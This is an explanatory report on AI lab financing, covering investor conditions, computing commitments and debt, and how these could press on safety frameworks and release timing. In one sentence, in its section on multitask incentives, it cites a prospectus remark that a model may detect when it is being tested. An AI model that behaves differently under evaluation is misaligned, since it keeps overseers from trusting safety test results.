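# Investor terms, valuation pressure and the safety frameworks of AI labs

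## How AI labs are financed and what their safety frameworks promise

A frontier AI lab is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models of its day. Anthropic, which makes Claude, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, are the two best-known independent ones. Google DeepMind and Meta's AI group are part of much larger companies, and xAI belongs to Elon Musk's SpaceX. Training and running these models requires data centres full of specialised chips, which the independent labs have paid for largely with money from investors who expect a return.

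The same labs have published safety frameworks, policies in which a lab lists the dangerous capabilities it will test for and says what it will do if it finds them in a model. These policies sometimes require a lab to hold a model back, and an investor who bought in because of that model could lose money from the delay.

### Where the money comes from

Labs need outside money because their costs come years before their income. Anthropic's accounts became public in October 2026, when it filed its prospectus (or S-1, which a company files with the US Securities and Exchange Commission before selling shares to the public). Its revenue was $41 million in 2023, $386 million in 2024 and $4.59 billion in 2025, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* (2026). Its operating loss grew from $2.98 billion in 2024 to $8.06 billion in 2025. Computing is the largest expense. It equaled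 201% of revenue in the first half of 2025 and 55% in the first half of 2026, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026). Labs also have to book much of their computing capacity years ahead, before they know how much their customers will use.

By mid-2026 Anthropic's income nearly covered its running costs. It made a small operating profit in the second quarter and held $112.4 billion in cash, according to Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic's IPO prospectus*, while OpenAI's losses deepened. Anthropic therefore no longer needs to please its backers to survive the next quarter, but it still needs help paying for what it has ordered. News' *Anthropic shares rise over 30% in market debut* (2026) put its commitments for computing and infrastructure at about $895.4 billion, with about $70 billion due within twelve months.

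Four kinds of backer supply this money, and Anthropic has drawn on all of them.

Venture capital funds buy shares in young companies, expecting a few large successes to pay for many failures. Sovereign funds invest a state's money, sometimes in the same companies. Asianet Newsable's *Why Anthropic's IPO Might Just Be Juicier Than OpenAI's* (2025) lists the venture firms Thrive Capital and Khosla Ventures and the Abu Dhabi fund MGX among OpenAI's investors. Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion by June 2026, but that total includes money from its suppliers, so these kinds of funds contributed less than that.

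Those suppliers are strategic investors, which also sell to the lab, distribute its products or buy from it. Google, Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Micron, Microsoft and the chipmaker TSMC together invested $26 billion in Anthropic alongside its November 2026 stock-market listing, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Stock Jumps 38% In Nasdaq Debut After Record $107.3B IPO* (2026). Their shares carry no votes, so any influence these companies have over Anthropic must come from elsewhere, such as the supply of chips. Some of the money also returns to the investors. When Microsoft and Nvidia agreed in late 2025 to invest up to $15 billion between them, Anthropic agreed to buy $30 billion of computing from Microsoft, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic taps IPO lawyers as it races towards listing ahead of OpenAI* (2025).

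Lenders expect repayment with interest but no share of the company's gains. The research group Epoch AI traced Anthropic's borrowing in *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) and found $34.5 billion of debt for chips and about $15.2 billion for data centres. Separate companies created for each deal borrow the money and ultimately repay it from the payments Anthropic has promised for the chips and buildings.

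Public shareholders were the last group to invest in the labs. Anthropic sold 956 million new shares at $83 each, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026), which comes to about $79 billion before fees. SpaceX had gone public in June, taking xAI with it, and raised $75 billion.

Google DeepMind and Meta's AI group don't have to persuade outside investors to fund their next model. Much of the money comes from their parent companies' advertising and, in Google's case, cloud computing, so a late release hurts the parent without threatening its income. This protection is limited, though. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* noted that Google announced plans to raise $80 billion for its AI buildout, and Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* described both Google and Meta as seeking fresh funding for data centres.

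### The vocabulary of the deals

Investors often pay a large sum in tranches, meaning instalments, and may make each one depend on a condition. The lenders behind Anthropic's chips release their money in about 16 stages as the equipment arrives, so they never have much more at risk than the hardware they could seize. (Bankers also use "tranche" for layers of debt that rank differently in the queue for repayment. The sense that matters for release schedules is the instalment.)

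A convertible note is a loan that can turn into shares on agreed terms. When a lab's valuation rises, the shares that the noteholder can claim are worth more, and accounting rules require the lab to book the increase as a loss. A News attributed $94.3 billion of Anthropic's $104 billion net loss for the first nine months of 2026 to revaluations of this kind, mainly of convertible notes. These revaluations took no cash out of the company, so the headline loss does not prove that Anthropic is desperate for money.

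Under a take-or-pay contract, the buyer pays for capacity whether or not it uses it. Anthropic plans to spend $111 billion with Google, $110 billion with Amazon and $31 billion with Microsoft "regardless of actual usage", according to a Wall Street Journal account of its prospectus quoted by the newsletter writer thezvi in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. Anthropic's agreement with SpaceX is more flexible. It pays $1.25 billion a month, and either side can end the agreement with 90 days' notice, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026).

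Run rate is recent revenue scaled up to a full year. Anthropic took in about $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, which gives a run rate of $68 billion. Over the twelve months to the end of September, it took in about $35 billion. Both figures are accurate, but the larger one, which labs and their investors like to quote, represents a year's revenue only if customers keep buying at the latest pace. By coincidence, Anthropic owes close to $68 billion for computing over the following year.

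Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' interests against a stated public purpose. Its corporate filings give that purpose as developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly "for the long term benefit of humanity" (Willison, 2026). The directors can therefore accept lower profits for the sake of safety, but the requirement to balance these interests doesn't specify how much lower.

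### How a safety framework works

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, introduced the idea of a safety framework in 2023. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the first such framework, took effect on 19 September of that year, and OpenAI followed on 18 December with its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023). Labs use different terms, but most frameworks follow roughly the same sequence. Anthropic's 2025 threshold for biological weapons illustrates that sequence.

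The lab starts by naming a danger and a plausible way it could happen. In this case, someone with modest training could use a model to make a weapon they couldn't have made alone.

Next, the policy sets a capability threshold, the level of ability at which stronger safeguards become necessary. Anthropic called this threshold CBRN-3, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model reaches it if it can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to create or obtain such weapons and deploy them, according to the wording reproduced in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). The policy gives an undergraduate science degree as an example of a basic background.

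Then the lab tests the model. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an earlier model, Anthropic ran uplift trials, which measure how much access to the model helps novices. It also measured how far the model could automate acquiring a pathogen, and scored it on LAB-Bench, an open set of biology questions. Testers have to elicit the most the model can do, because a less thorough test will miss abilities that a determined user finds later. This takes time, so testing is the step that a fixed launch date is most likely to compromise.

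The lab applies the safeguards if the model reaches the threshold or if the lab can't show that it falls short. Security measures make it harder to steal the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. A thief who had the weights could run the model without restrictions. Deployment measures limit what ordinary users can get from the model.

The last step is deciding whether to release the model. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with both sets of safeguards switched on as a precaution (Anthropic, *Activating AI Safety Level 3 protections*, 2025), although it had not established that the model met the CBRN-3 definition. OpenAI reasoned similarly in August 2026, when it could not rule out that a new model had reached the company's top threshold for cyberattacks.

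OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* bars the company from deploying a model at its "High" threshold until it has "sufficiently minimized" the risks. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards for doing so, but OpenAI's leadership can override the group. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades nine AI companies, urged OpenAI to remove that power.

These rules depend on how a lab interprets "significantly" and "sufficiently". A lab that wants to ship on time can stay within its framework by deciding that the help a model gives a novice falls a little short of significant. An outsider who sees only the published test results will struggle to tell whether the launch date influenced that decision. The Institute's reviewers asked for measurable thresholds for roughly this reason. Such thresholds would leave less room for judgement, though someone would still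 have to decide which test stands in for a real attack.

More AI companies promise safeguards in their safety frameworks than promise to halt deployment or development. METR counted twelve companies with a framework in December 2025. All twelve described deployment safeguards, but only nine set conditions for halting a deployment and eight for halting development. All twelve also provided for changing the policy later. The second key update (2025) of the *International AI Safety Report*, an expert review written for governments, gives a similar total of at least twelve companies, more than double the number at the start of that year.

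At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen AI companies promised to publish a safety framework, and four more joined later. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six signatories that had not done so, including France's Mistral and China's Zhipu. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute still found no published framework at Zhipu (now Z.ai), Alibaba Cloud or DeepSeek.

Safety frameworks are no longer purely voluntary for the largest American labs. California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026 according to the National Law Review's *California's SB 53* (2026), requires large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with a framework, though they still choose their own thresholds.

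### Three grades of evidence, and the problem of rivalry

People often claim that investors' money has distorted a lab's safety decisions. The credibility of such a claim depends on the evidence for it.

The best evidence is a written term that anyone can read in a contract, prospectus or framework, but it proves only what the term provides. Anthropic's contract with Google obliges Anthropic to pay for computing it might not use. The payments give Anthropic a reason to want revenue early, but concluding that they lead to hurried safety tests is an inference that needs separate evidence.

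Pressure reported by people involved ranks below that. Two sources told Reuters in October 2026 that OpenAI was moving quickly to secure investors' commitments before Anthropic listed, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026). Such testimony can reveal things that no contract records. But sources may have a grievance or see only part of the company, and an employee can know that a test was short without knowing who wanted it short.

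Timing alone is the weakest grade of evidence linking a lab's financing to changes in its safety framework. Anthropic's rewritten framework, version 3.0, took effect on 24 February 2026, and Epoch AI dates much of the company's borrowing for chips and data centres to early 2026. But Anthropic released five versions of its framework between February and July of that year, up to *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). When a company revises its policy and raises money that often, the two will coincide every few weeks by chance.

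Even good evidence that a lab hurried doesn't establish why it hurried. A lab is under investor pressure if a current or potential funder will make it worse off for waiting, and it faces rivalry if another lab's progress will do so. In late 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, responded to the success of Google's Gemini 3 by declaring a "code red" and pausing work on advertising and shopping tools to focus on improving ChatGPT. Rivalry is enough to explain that decision, with or without investor pressure.

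Competition for customers and pressure from investors reinforce each other. Yeni Şafak reported that more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in a recent quarter came from models less than six months old. In its draft prospectus, the company called a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases necessary to stay competitive, according to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*. A lab that misses a release loses customers to a rival, its revenue run rate falls, and investors lower its valuation. A manager who says "we had to ship" could be referring to the customers, the revenue or the valuation, and may not have considered which.

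The labs' own documents mostly cite competitors as the reason for loosening safety commitments. Some frameworks contain a competitor clause, which lets the lab relax a safeguard or proceed because of what other labs do. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy has an appendix on commitments related to competitors. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally, some of them citing competitors. These stated reasons deserve some suspicion, since it is easier to defend such a change publicly by citing reckless competitors than by admitting to pressure from shareholders.

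If dependence on outside investors were the main reason labs broke their safety pledges, Google DeepMind and Meta should have kept theirs better than Anthropic and OpenAI did. By the Institute's account, they didn't. This supports rivalry between labs as the explanation, but only weakly, because Meta and Google DeepMind's parent, Alphabet, also answer to shareholders and have been looking for new money. A contract that made payment depend on a release, or a witness who heard an investor ask for one, would be much stronger evidence that investors were the cause.

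## Investment paid only when conditions are met

Many investors in AI labs have promised money on the condition that the lab does something first, and a few of their contracts are public. If a lab had promised an investor a new model by a certain date, that promise should appear in one of these contracts.

### Why investors pay in stages

An investor who pays in stages keeps the right to stop. Suppose a venture needs $10 billion, has an even chance of proving worthless, and must spend $3 billion before anyone can tell. If it fails, an investor who paid everything at the start loses $10 billion, while one who paid only the first stage loses $3 billion. Founders would often rather keep spending other people's money than admit defeat, so requiring them to come back and ask for more also protects the investor.

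The economist Paul Gompers tested this reasoning on 794 venture-backed companies in *Optimal Investment, Monitoring, and the Staging of Venture Capital* (1995). If investors stage funding to monitor companies, they should check more often on those that would leave little to sell if they failed and whose managers have the most room for pet projects. Gompers found roughly this pattern, with shorter gaps between funding rounds in industries with few tangible assets, heavy research spending and market values far above book value. An AI lab whose main asset is a set of trained weights that a rival may surpass within months fits this description well.

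The investors Gompers studied could reassess a company before each round and offer a new price. Several of the AI deals instead set the condition for payment in advance, and sometimes the price too. This protects the lab if an investor loses confidence, but the parties have to write a condition that lawyers can check, perhaps years in advance.

In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991), Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom explained the danger of paying for what can be checked. One of their examples is a teacher who is paid according to pupils' test scores and so neglects whatever the test leaves out. In their model, the best reward for measured work rises and falls with B₁ − kB₂, where B₁ is the payer's gain from a little more measured work, B₂ is the payer's gain from a little more unmeasured work, and k is the amount of unmeasured work the worker drops for each extra unit of measured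 work. If the two kinds of work don't compete, k is zero and a strong reward does no harm. If kB₂ is larger than B₁, the payer does better to offer no bonus.

In an AI lab, revenue is measured but much of the safety testing is not. Anthropic's draft prospectus, as summarised by The Indian Express, indicates that safety research and model development compete for the same limited computing power, money and skilled researchers. The prospectus also describes a "significant limitation" on measuring safety, since a model may detect that it is being tested.

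Under this theory, a lab paid for revenue may still run safety tests. Holmström and Milgrom allowed for workers who do a reasonable amount without any bonus, and a lab has its reputation and its staff's convictions to consider. But the payer in their model cares about both kinds of work, whereas much of the benefit of a careful safety test goes to people other than the investor. An investor might therefore choose a sales condition that is good for the investor and bad for everyone else.

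### What each deal required

The main conditional deals appear below, grouped by what they required of the lab.

| Deal | Conditional money | Condition | Deadline | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's funding round, October 2024 | $6.6 billion, reportedly reclaimable | Corporate restructuring | Two years | OpenAI restructured in October 2025 |
| SoftBank in OpenAI, March 2025 | $10 billion of SoftBank's $30 billion | Corporate restructuring | 31 December 2025 | SoftBank paid in full |
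| Amazon in OpenAI, February 2026 | $35 billion of $50 billion | A US listing or an undisclosed milestone, reportedly AGI | 31 December 2028, or earlier in some cases | Amazon paid in full by 31 July 2026, without a listing |
| SoftBank in OpenAI, February 2026 | $30 billion in three instalments | Fixed dates | 1 October 2026 | SoftBank paid in full |
| Nvidia in OpenAI, February 2026 | $30 billion, reportedly in three instalments | Not public | Not public | Payment dates not public |
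| Nvidia's letter of intent with OpenAI, September 2025 | Up to $100 billion | Gigawatts of Nvidia systems installed | None announced | Nvidia joined the 2026 round with $30 billion instead |
| AMD's warrants for OpenAI, October 2025 | Up to 160 million AMD shares | Gigawatts of AMD chips installed, AMD's share price and other milestones | October 2030 | First gigawatt planned for the second half of 2026 |
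| Amazon in Anthropic, April 2026 | Up to $20 billion | Commercial milestones | Not public | Amazon invested $10 billion in the second quarter, including $5 billion due at signing |
| Google in Anthropic, April 2026 | Up to $30 billion, by press accounts | Performance targets | Not public | Not public |

### Corporate form: OpenAI's restructuring

Until October 2025, a nonprofit controlled OpenAI, and investors in its commercial arm were entitled to profits only up to a cap. New investors wanted ordinary shares. In October 2024, OpenAI raised $6.6 billion at a valuation of $157 billion. The contract isn't public, but press accounts said that the investors could ask for their money back if OpenAI didn't restructure within two years.

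SoftBank, the Japanese technology investor, set a tighter deadline five months later. In SoftBank Group's *Announcement Regarding Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2025), the company committed "up to" $40 billion and planned to pass $10 billion of that on to co-investors. Ghaffary (2025), citing a person familiar with the deal, reported in *OpenAI finalizes $40 billion funding at $300 billion value* that SoftBank could cut its own share from $30 billion to $20 billion if OpenAI hadn't finished restructuring by the end of the year. OpenAI would then have been free to look for the missing $10 billion elsewhere.

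OpenAI completed the restructuring on 28 October 2025. Its commercial arm became a public benefit corporation, and the attorneys general of Delaware and California gained some safety powers. SoftBank paid its last $22.5 billion on 26 December, five days before the deadline, according to SoftBank Group's *Completion of Additional $22.5 Billion Investment in OpenAI* (2025).

Of the conditions in the table, this one is the most clearly connected to something a lab later did, but it didn't determine the whole result. Ghaffary reported that the plan in March 2025 was to make the commercial arm independent of the nonprofit. OpenAI dropped that part in May after discussions with the attorneys general, and SoftBank still paid in full. OpenAI also had its own reason to restructure, since it would need to sell shares to many more investors.

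This condition concerned the body that could overrule OpenAI's managers about a release, not the release of any model, so its effect on safety could extend beyond any single launch.

### A listing or a milestone: Amazon's $35 billion

When Amazon and OpenAI announced their deal on 27 February 2026, Amazon promised an initial $15 billion and another $35 billion "in the coming months when certain conditions are met". Two days earlier, while the companies were still negotiating, The Information had reported that the $35 billion could depend on OpenAI going public or reaching artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI on a par with human abilities. Its sources were three people who had communicated with OpenAI executives.

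The contract is attached to Amazon's *Form 8-K* (2026), a notice filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. It confirms the listing condition and shows that Amazon's obligation ran until 31 December 2028, so the "coming months" in the announcement could have meant almost three years. The obligation would end early if the two companies' separate collaboration agreement ended, or twelve months after a listing if a certain undisclosed event had occurred beforehand and not been resolved.

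Amazon could buy the shares at any time before a listing. It had to buy all the remaining shares in two situations. One was a US listing, with payment due four weeks after OpenAI gave notice or five business days after it publicly filed its prospectus, whichever was later. OpenAI could therefore receive the money before its shares began trading. The other was a "Mandatory Funding Event", after which Amazon had five business days to pay. Amazon blacked out the definition of that event in the public copy.

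That event may have been AGI, but no public document confirms it. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026) described it as a technological milestone. GeekWire took a remark by OpenAI's Sam Altman as a sign that AGI wasn't involved: "We're not doing new deals that stop when AGI gets reached." The remark is weak evidence, because Altman was ruling out deals that end when AGI is reached, not payments that fall due then.

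The price was also fixed, at $34,999,999,447.98 for 50,895,254 shares, or about $687.69 each. The conditions therefore mattered most if OpenAI's shares became worth less than that, because Amazon would then prefer to keep its money, and OpenAI would need a listing or the undisclosed milestone to make it pay. If the shares became worth more, Amazon had good reason to buy early without waiting for any condition.

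Amazon ended up paying early. Its first-quarter report, quoted in Calcbench's *Amazon Offers Glimpse Into AI Investments* (2026), still described the purchase as a future obligation. According to PYMNTS's *Amazon Completes $50 Billion Investment in OpenAI*, Amazon then paid $13.7 billion in the second quarter and the remaining $21.3 billion in July. OpenAI hadn't gone public, and Amazon didn't explain why it had paid.

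Amazon's purchase of $13.7 billion looks voluntary, because a Mandatory Funding Event would have obliged it to buy everything at once. But the contract also allowed a partial purchase where the law didn't yet permit the whole, so this one may have been compulsory. The final $21.3 billion could also have been either. The payment doesn't show that OpenAI had reached AGI, or even that it had met a milestone. Two days before Amazon's disclosure, ChatGPT was reportedly approaching one billion weekly users, seven months later than OpenAI had first projected.

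### Dates, gigawatts and sales

Some instalments require the lab only to wait. SoftBank Group's *Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2026) scheduled three payments of $10 billion, for 1 April, 1 July and 1 October 2026. SoftBank borrowed the full amount of the first payment on the day it paid, according to SoftBank Group's *Execution of Follow-on Investment (First Tranche) in OpenAI* (2026). It did the same for the second and sold bonds to fund the third. The schedule seems to have suited SoftBank's need to raise cash more than any wish to check on OpenAI.

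The only published exception to those dates was that a listing could have brought the third instalment forward, according to SoftBank Group's *Execution of Follow-on Investment (Second Tranche) in OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI didn't list in time, and SoftBank paid on schedule, which took its total investment to $64.6 billion and its stake to about 13%, according to TNOnline's *SoftBank investe mais US$ 10 bilhões na OpenAI*. Nvidia's $30 billion in the same round was also to come in three instalments, according to PYMNTS's *Amazon's $50 Billion OpenAI Investment Could Hinge on AGI*, but their terms aren't public.

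Nvidia had earlier proposed a much larger deal. In September 2025 it signed a letter of intent to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, releasing the money as OpenAI installed each gigawatt of Nvidia systems. The plan called for at least ten gigawatts, each about the output of a large nuclear reactor. Either side can normally drop a letter of intent, and Nvidia put $30 billion into the 2026 round instead. OpenAI therefore never had $100 billion under contract that it could lose by installing chips slowly.

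In October 2025 AMD, Nvidia's smaller rival, gave OpenAI warrants, which are rights to buy shares at a set price, for up to 160 million AMD shares at one cent each. OpenAI earns them in stages as it installs up to six gigawatts of AMD chips. The later stages also require AMD's share price to rise, up to $600 for the last one, and OpenAI must meet technical and commercial milestones that AMD hasn't fully published. The deal works more like a customer rebate than an investment, but it rewards OpenAI for expanding in much the same way.

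Anthropic's conditional funding depends on its business performance. According to *Anthropic's S-1* (Smalera, 2026), a reconstruction of the company's finances from public reports, Amazon agreed in April 2026 to invest $5 billion immediately and up to $20 billion more as Anthropic met commercial milestones. In the same agreement, Anthropic committed to spend more than $100 billion with Amazon's cloud business over ten years. Google agreed that month to invest $10 billion immediately and up to $30 billion more if Anthropic met performance targets, according to press accounts. Neither investor has published its targets. Nvidia and Microsoft had earlier also promised Anthropic "up to" a stated sum, Business Standard reported, but there is no public explanation of what would lead them to invest the full amount.

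Amazon invested $10 billion in Anthropic in the second quarter of 2026, $5 billion more than the sum due at signing, according to Newsquawk's *Amazon (AMZN) invested USD 10bln in Anthropic non-voting preferred stock* (2026). Anthropic may have met a first milestone, or Amazon may have chosen to invest more in the funding round Anthropic closed in May. Smalera notes that $15 billion of that round was money that large cloud companies had already committed, but does not say what released it.

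Amazon's shares in Anthropic carry no votes, so a milestone gives Amazon influence that the shares don't. Amazon can also affect whether Anthropic meets a sales target. Customers bought 47% of Anthropic's 2025 sales through Amazon's and Google's cloud platforms, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026). If Amazon promotes Claude to its cloud customers, it brings forward its own next payment to Anthropic. No public evidence shows Amazon using that position to influence a release.

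### How a condition could affect a release date

No public term in any of these deals sets a date for releasing a model, mentions a safety framework, or pays a lab for skipping a test. But some terms are confidential. Amazon withheld the milestone in its OpenAI contract and two conditions under the heading "Commercial Agreements", and Anthropic's investors haven't published their targets. Any of these undisclosed terms could include a release date, though there is no positive reason to think so.

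An investment condition can influence model releases even if it doesn't mention them. Sales milestones are the most likely to do so. More than four-fifths of Anthropic's 2025 revenue came from customers who pay by usage, Business Standard reported. These customers can start spending on a new model the day it appears and switch to a rival's just as quickly. If Anthropic postponed a model for another month of tests, it would lose a month of that extra spending and might reach a revenue milestone late. The delay would cost it an instalment only if the milestone had a deadline or Amazon lost interest in the meantime.

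Even then the pressure would be modest, because all $20 billion of Amazon's conditional money would have added only about 15% to the cash and short-term investments Anthropic held on 30 June 2026, according to Mint's figures.

A condition that a lab list its shares can push it to release a model sooner or to delay it. A successful new model improves the sales figures in a prospectus, so a lab planning to list may want to release one beforehand. But a dangerous release in the same months could wreck the listing, so the lab's lawyers might well favour a delay.

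An AGI condition would reward a lab for a claim about what its model can do. Depending on how the contract defines AGI, an unreleased model might meet the condition. The lab would then be tempted to overstate its model's capabilities, while a safety framework may give it a reason to understate them.

Whether a lab meets a condition based on gigawatts depends mostly on builders, chip deliveries and power connections. A lab can still install chips if it postpones a model, but it will find them harder to pay for if a major source of revenue arrives late. The computing bills would then put pressure on the lab to release the model, and the investor's condition would add to the reward for spending more on computing.

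The restructuring was only loosely connected to release dates, because OpenAI could complete it without a new model. But it needed the cooperation of two attorneys general who were asking about safety. A reckless launch in mid-2025 could have made them harder to satisfy, and $10 billion of investment depended on the restructuring.

Amazon's $35 billion commitment to OpenAI would end if the companies' collaboration agreement ended. Under that agreement, OpenAI was to supply models for Amazon's own products and to customers of its cloud. OpenAI could have lost the money if it had withheld promised models for safety reasons and that had entitled Amazon to terminate the agreement. The agreement isn't public, so nobody outside the two companies can check whether Amazon would have had that right.

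The same contract gave OpenAI a financial reason to be careful. Before any stock market listing, Amazon had to pay only if OpenAI's assurances about its business were still true, apart from errors too small to have a "Material Adverse Effect". An accident serious enough to make one of those assurances badly wrong could have released Amazon from paying.

### What a delay would have cost OpenAI

Suppose it is the start of April 2026 and Amazon still owes the whole $35 billion. OpenAI's managers think they have a 70% chance of meeting one of the two conditions before the deadline. They are considering a longer round of safety tests, which would delay a model and lower that chance to 60%. (These percentages are invented.)

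| | Chance of meeting a condition | Expected funding |
|---|---|---|
| Release on schedule | 70% | $24.5 billion |
| Release after longer tests | 60% | $21.0 billion |
| Difference | 10 percentage points | $3.5 billion |

Ten points is a large effect for a short delay when the deadline is 33 months away. An effect that large would have been more plausible for SoftBank's condition in late 2025, when OpenAI had only weeks left to meet it, though that condition didn't depend on a model.

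The $3.5 billion also overstates what OpenAI would lose, because the money buys shares. If Amazon doesn't pay, OpenAI keeps the shares and can offer them to someone else. At a fair price, the shares are worth as much as the missing cash. OpenAI loses only if it has to sell them for less or can't find a buyer in time.

If other investors replaced four-fifths of the missing $3.5 billion, or $2.8 billion, at a price 10% below Amazon's, OpenAI would have to give up about $0.3 billion more in shares, valued at Amazon's price. It would also go without the other $0.7 billion. If each of those dollars would have earned 20 cents more than it cost, OpenAI would lose another $0.14 billion. The total loss would be about $0.45 billion, or roughly an eighth of the missing $3.5 billion.

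That is still a lot of money to weigh against a few weeks of testing, but it is small relative to OpenAI's spending plans. The company forecast that it would need $665 billion for computing over five years, according to the PYMNTS account of its February negotiations. At that average rate, the full $3.5 billion would cover about ten days of computing.

The estimate is least reliable when a lab is in trouble. If OpenAI missed a milestone because its models had fallen behind, other investors would notice and might refuse to replace Amazon's money at any reasonable price. The fixed share price would also matter. If OpenAI's shares had fallen to $500, Amazon's promise to pay $687.69 per share would have been worth about $9.6 billion to OpenAI beyond the value of the shares. A ten-point drop in the chance of collecting it would then have cost nearly $1 billion, not counting any difficulty in finding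 other investors. If the shares had risen to $900, Amazon would probably have bought them whether or not OpenAI met a condition, and the delay would have cost OpenAI almost nothing.

Any pressure from the $35 billion ended when Amazon finished paying it in July 2026. After that, OpenAI could postpone a model or a listing without risking any payment from Amazon.

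## Computing contracts and debt that fall due whatever the release schedule

Anthropic's computing bills would be harder to escape than an investor's condition, which it could miss and still carry on much as before. Most of the bills fall due whether or not it releases a model. The roughly $895 billion it has agreed to pay through 2045 is several times everything it has earned and raised, so most of the money has to come from future sales. If those sales depend on new models, the bills give Anthropic a reason to keep releasing them.

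### What Anthropic has to pay

The terms became public in Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed on 26 October and amended a week later. The company's contracts with Google, Amazon and Microsoft are take-or-pay. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) reports that their minimums totaled $276.2 billion after the amendment. The exit terms below come mostly from *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026). The lease figure is older and comes from a September draft that Reuters saw and CNA described in *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*.

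| Supplier | Amount | Runs until | Owed regardless of use? | Anthropic's way out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | At least $121.3 billion | July 2033 | Yes | A serious breach that Google fails to remedy |
| Amazon | At least $110.0 billion | April 2036 | Yes | A serious breach that Amazon fails to remedy |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | May 2033 | Yes | A serious breach by Microsoft, or capacity it never delivers |
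| SpaceXAI (SpaceX's AI unit) | Up to $120.5 billion | 2029 | Only at first | 90 days' notice, once initial periods end in January and March 2027 |
| Broadcom-related chip leases | About $161.2 billion | Varies | Largely | None, unless a party defaults |

Anthropic wrote in the draft, "If our actual spend falls short, we must pay Google the difference." Amazon's contract works the same way, according to Mint's *Explained*. If Anthropic used only $100 billion of Amazon's services by April 2036, it would owe Amazon roughly the remaining $10 billion. Anthropic pays as the suppliers hand over the capacity, so the bill is postponed if a data centre is late, but not if Anthropic delays a model's release.

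But withholding a model wouldn't usually leave the chips idle. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates that serving customers took at most 27% of Anthropic's computing spending in the first half of 2026. Training, research and the company's own use of Claude took most of the rest. During a delay, Anthropic could use its capacity for that work or for longer safety tests. It would owe its suppliers about the same amount as before, and its loss would be the revenue from the new model.

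The SpaceXAI agreements are the most flexible of the large contracts, but they have grown quickly. According to Zinner, later agreements raise Anthropic's monthly payments from the original $1.25 billion to about $3.1 billion once SpaceXAI has delivered all the capacity, which Anthropic expects in December 2026. SpaceXAI can also give notice, and if it did, Anthropic would have to find other chips quickly.

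Business Today reported that more than $450 billion of the $895.4 billion falls due by 2030, including about $70 billion within twelve months, and that roughly the same amount falls due between 2030 and 2045. According to Smalera, about $320 billion of the total is purchase commitments and the rest is leases. Anthropic excluded from the total another $150 billion to $175 billion that it expects to pay under arrangements without fixed dollar amounts.

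Anthropic chose to take on these commitments. It told investors that it needed them because access to computing would be the main limit on AI development, and it kept adding to them while it prepared to list its shares. Between the September draft and the November amendment, its minimum commitment to Microsoft rose by $13.5 billion and its minimum commitment to Google by about $10 billion.

### Where the money has to come from

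Anthropic's customers are far less committed to it than it is to its suppliers. Most of its revenue comes from businesses that pay by usage, and many can cut back or leave with little or no notice, according to Kahn's *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (2026). In June, customers had committed to about $10.8 billion of future purchases, less than a sixth of what Anthropic owes for computing over the next twelve months. Five customers accounted for a quarter of its revenue in the nine months to September, according to The Irish Times' *AI firm Anthropic begins countdown to IPO with prospectus filing* (2026).

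Anthropic also buys capacity 12 to 18 months before it needs it. This worked well while sales grew faster than planned. But Tom's Hardware estimated that the five largest deals will cost about $103 billion a year on average once the suppliers have delivered everything, more than twice Anthropic's annualized second-quarter revenue. Anthropic wrote in the prospectus that "we must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly" to generate the cash for these commitments.

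The company expects much of that growth to come from new models. In the draft prospectus, which Wang and Soni reviewed for Reuters, Anthropic attributed customers' usage, and therefore its revenue, to new models. It described a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases as "inherent to remaining at the frontier of AI development". The passage doesn't commit Anthropic to any particular model or release date. It is good evidence of what Anthropic believes about its business, though a company about to sell shares has reason to stress a steady supply of new products.

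Sales figures partly support the claim. Most of Anthropic's revenue in a recent quarter came from models less than six months old, but customers switch to new models when they appear, so some of that money would have gone to older models anyway. The newsletter writer thezvi blamed slower growth in the third quarter of 2026 partly on models that compared poorly with OpenAI's, and expected Claude Opus 5.5, released on 22 September, to reverse the slowdown. Anthropic's run rate then rose from $71 billion at the end of September to $81 billion at the end of October. That is growth of about 14% in a month, roughly the same monthly pace as in the third quarter, when revenue was 47% higher than in the second. Perhaps Anthropic needed Opus 5.5 to keep up that pace, or perhaps sales would have grown without it.

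Anthropic might also keep growing while it withholds a model. It has said that customers want more computing than it can supply, and as long as that lasts, it can use its existing models to sell new capacity as it arrives. A delay would still limit growth, because a new model can do more work on the same chips. By Anthropic's account, Opus 5.5 cut the cost of a task by about 40% compared with Opus 5.

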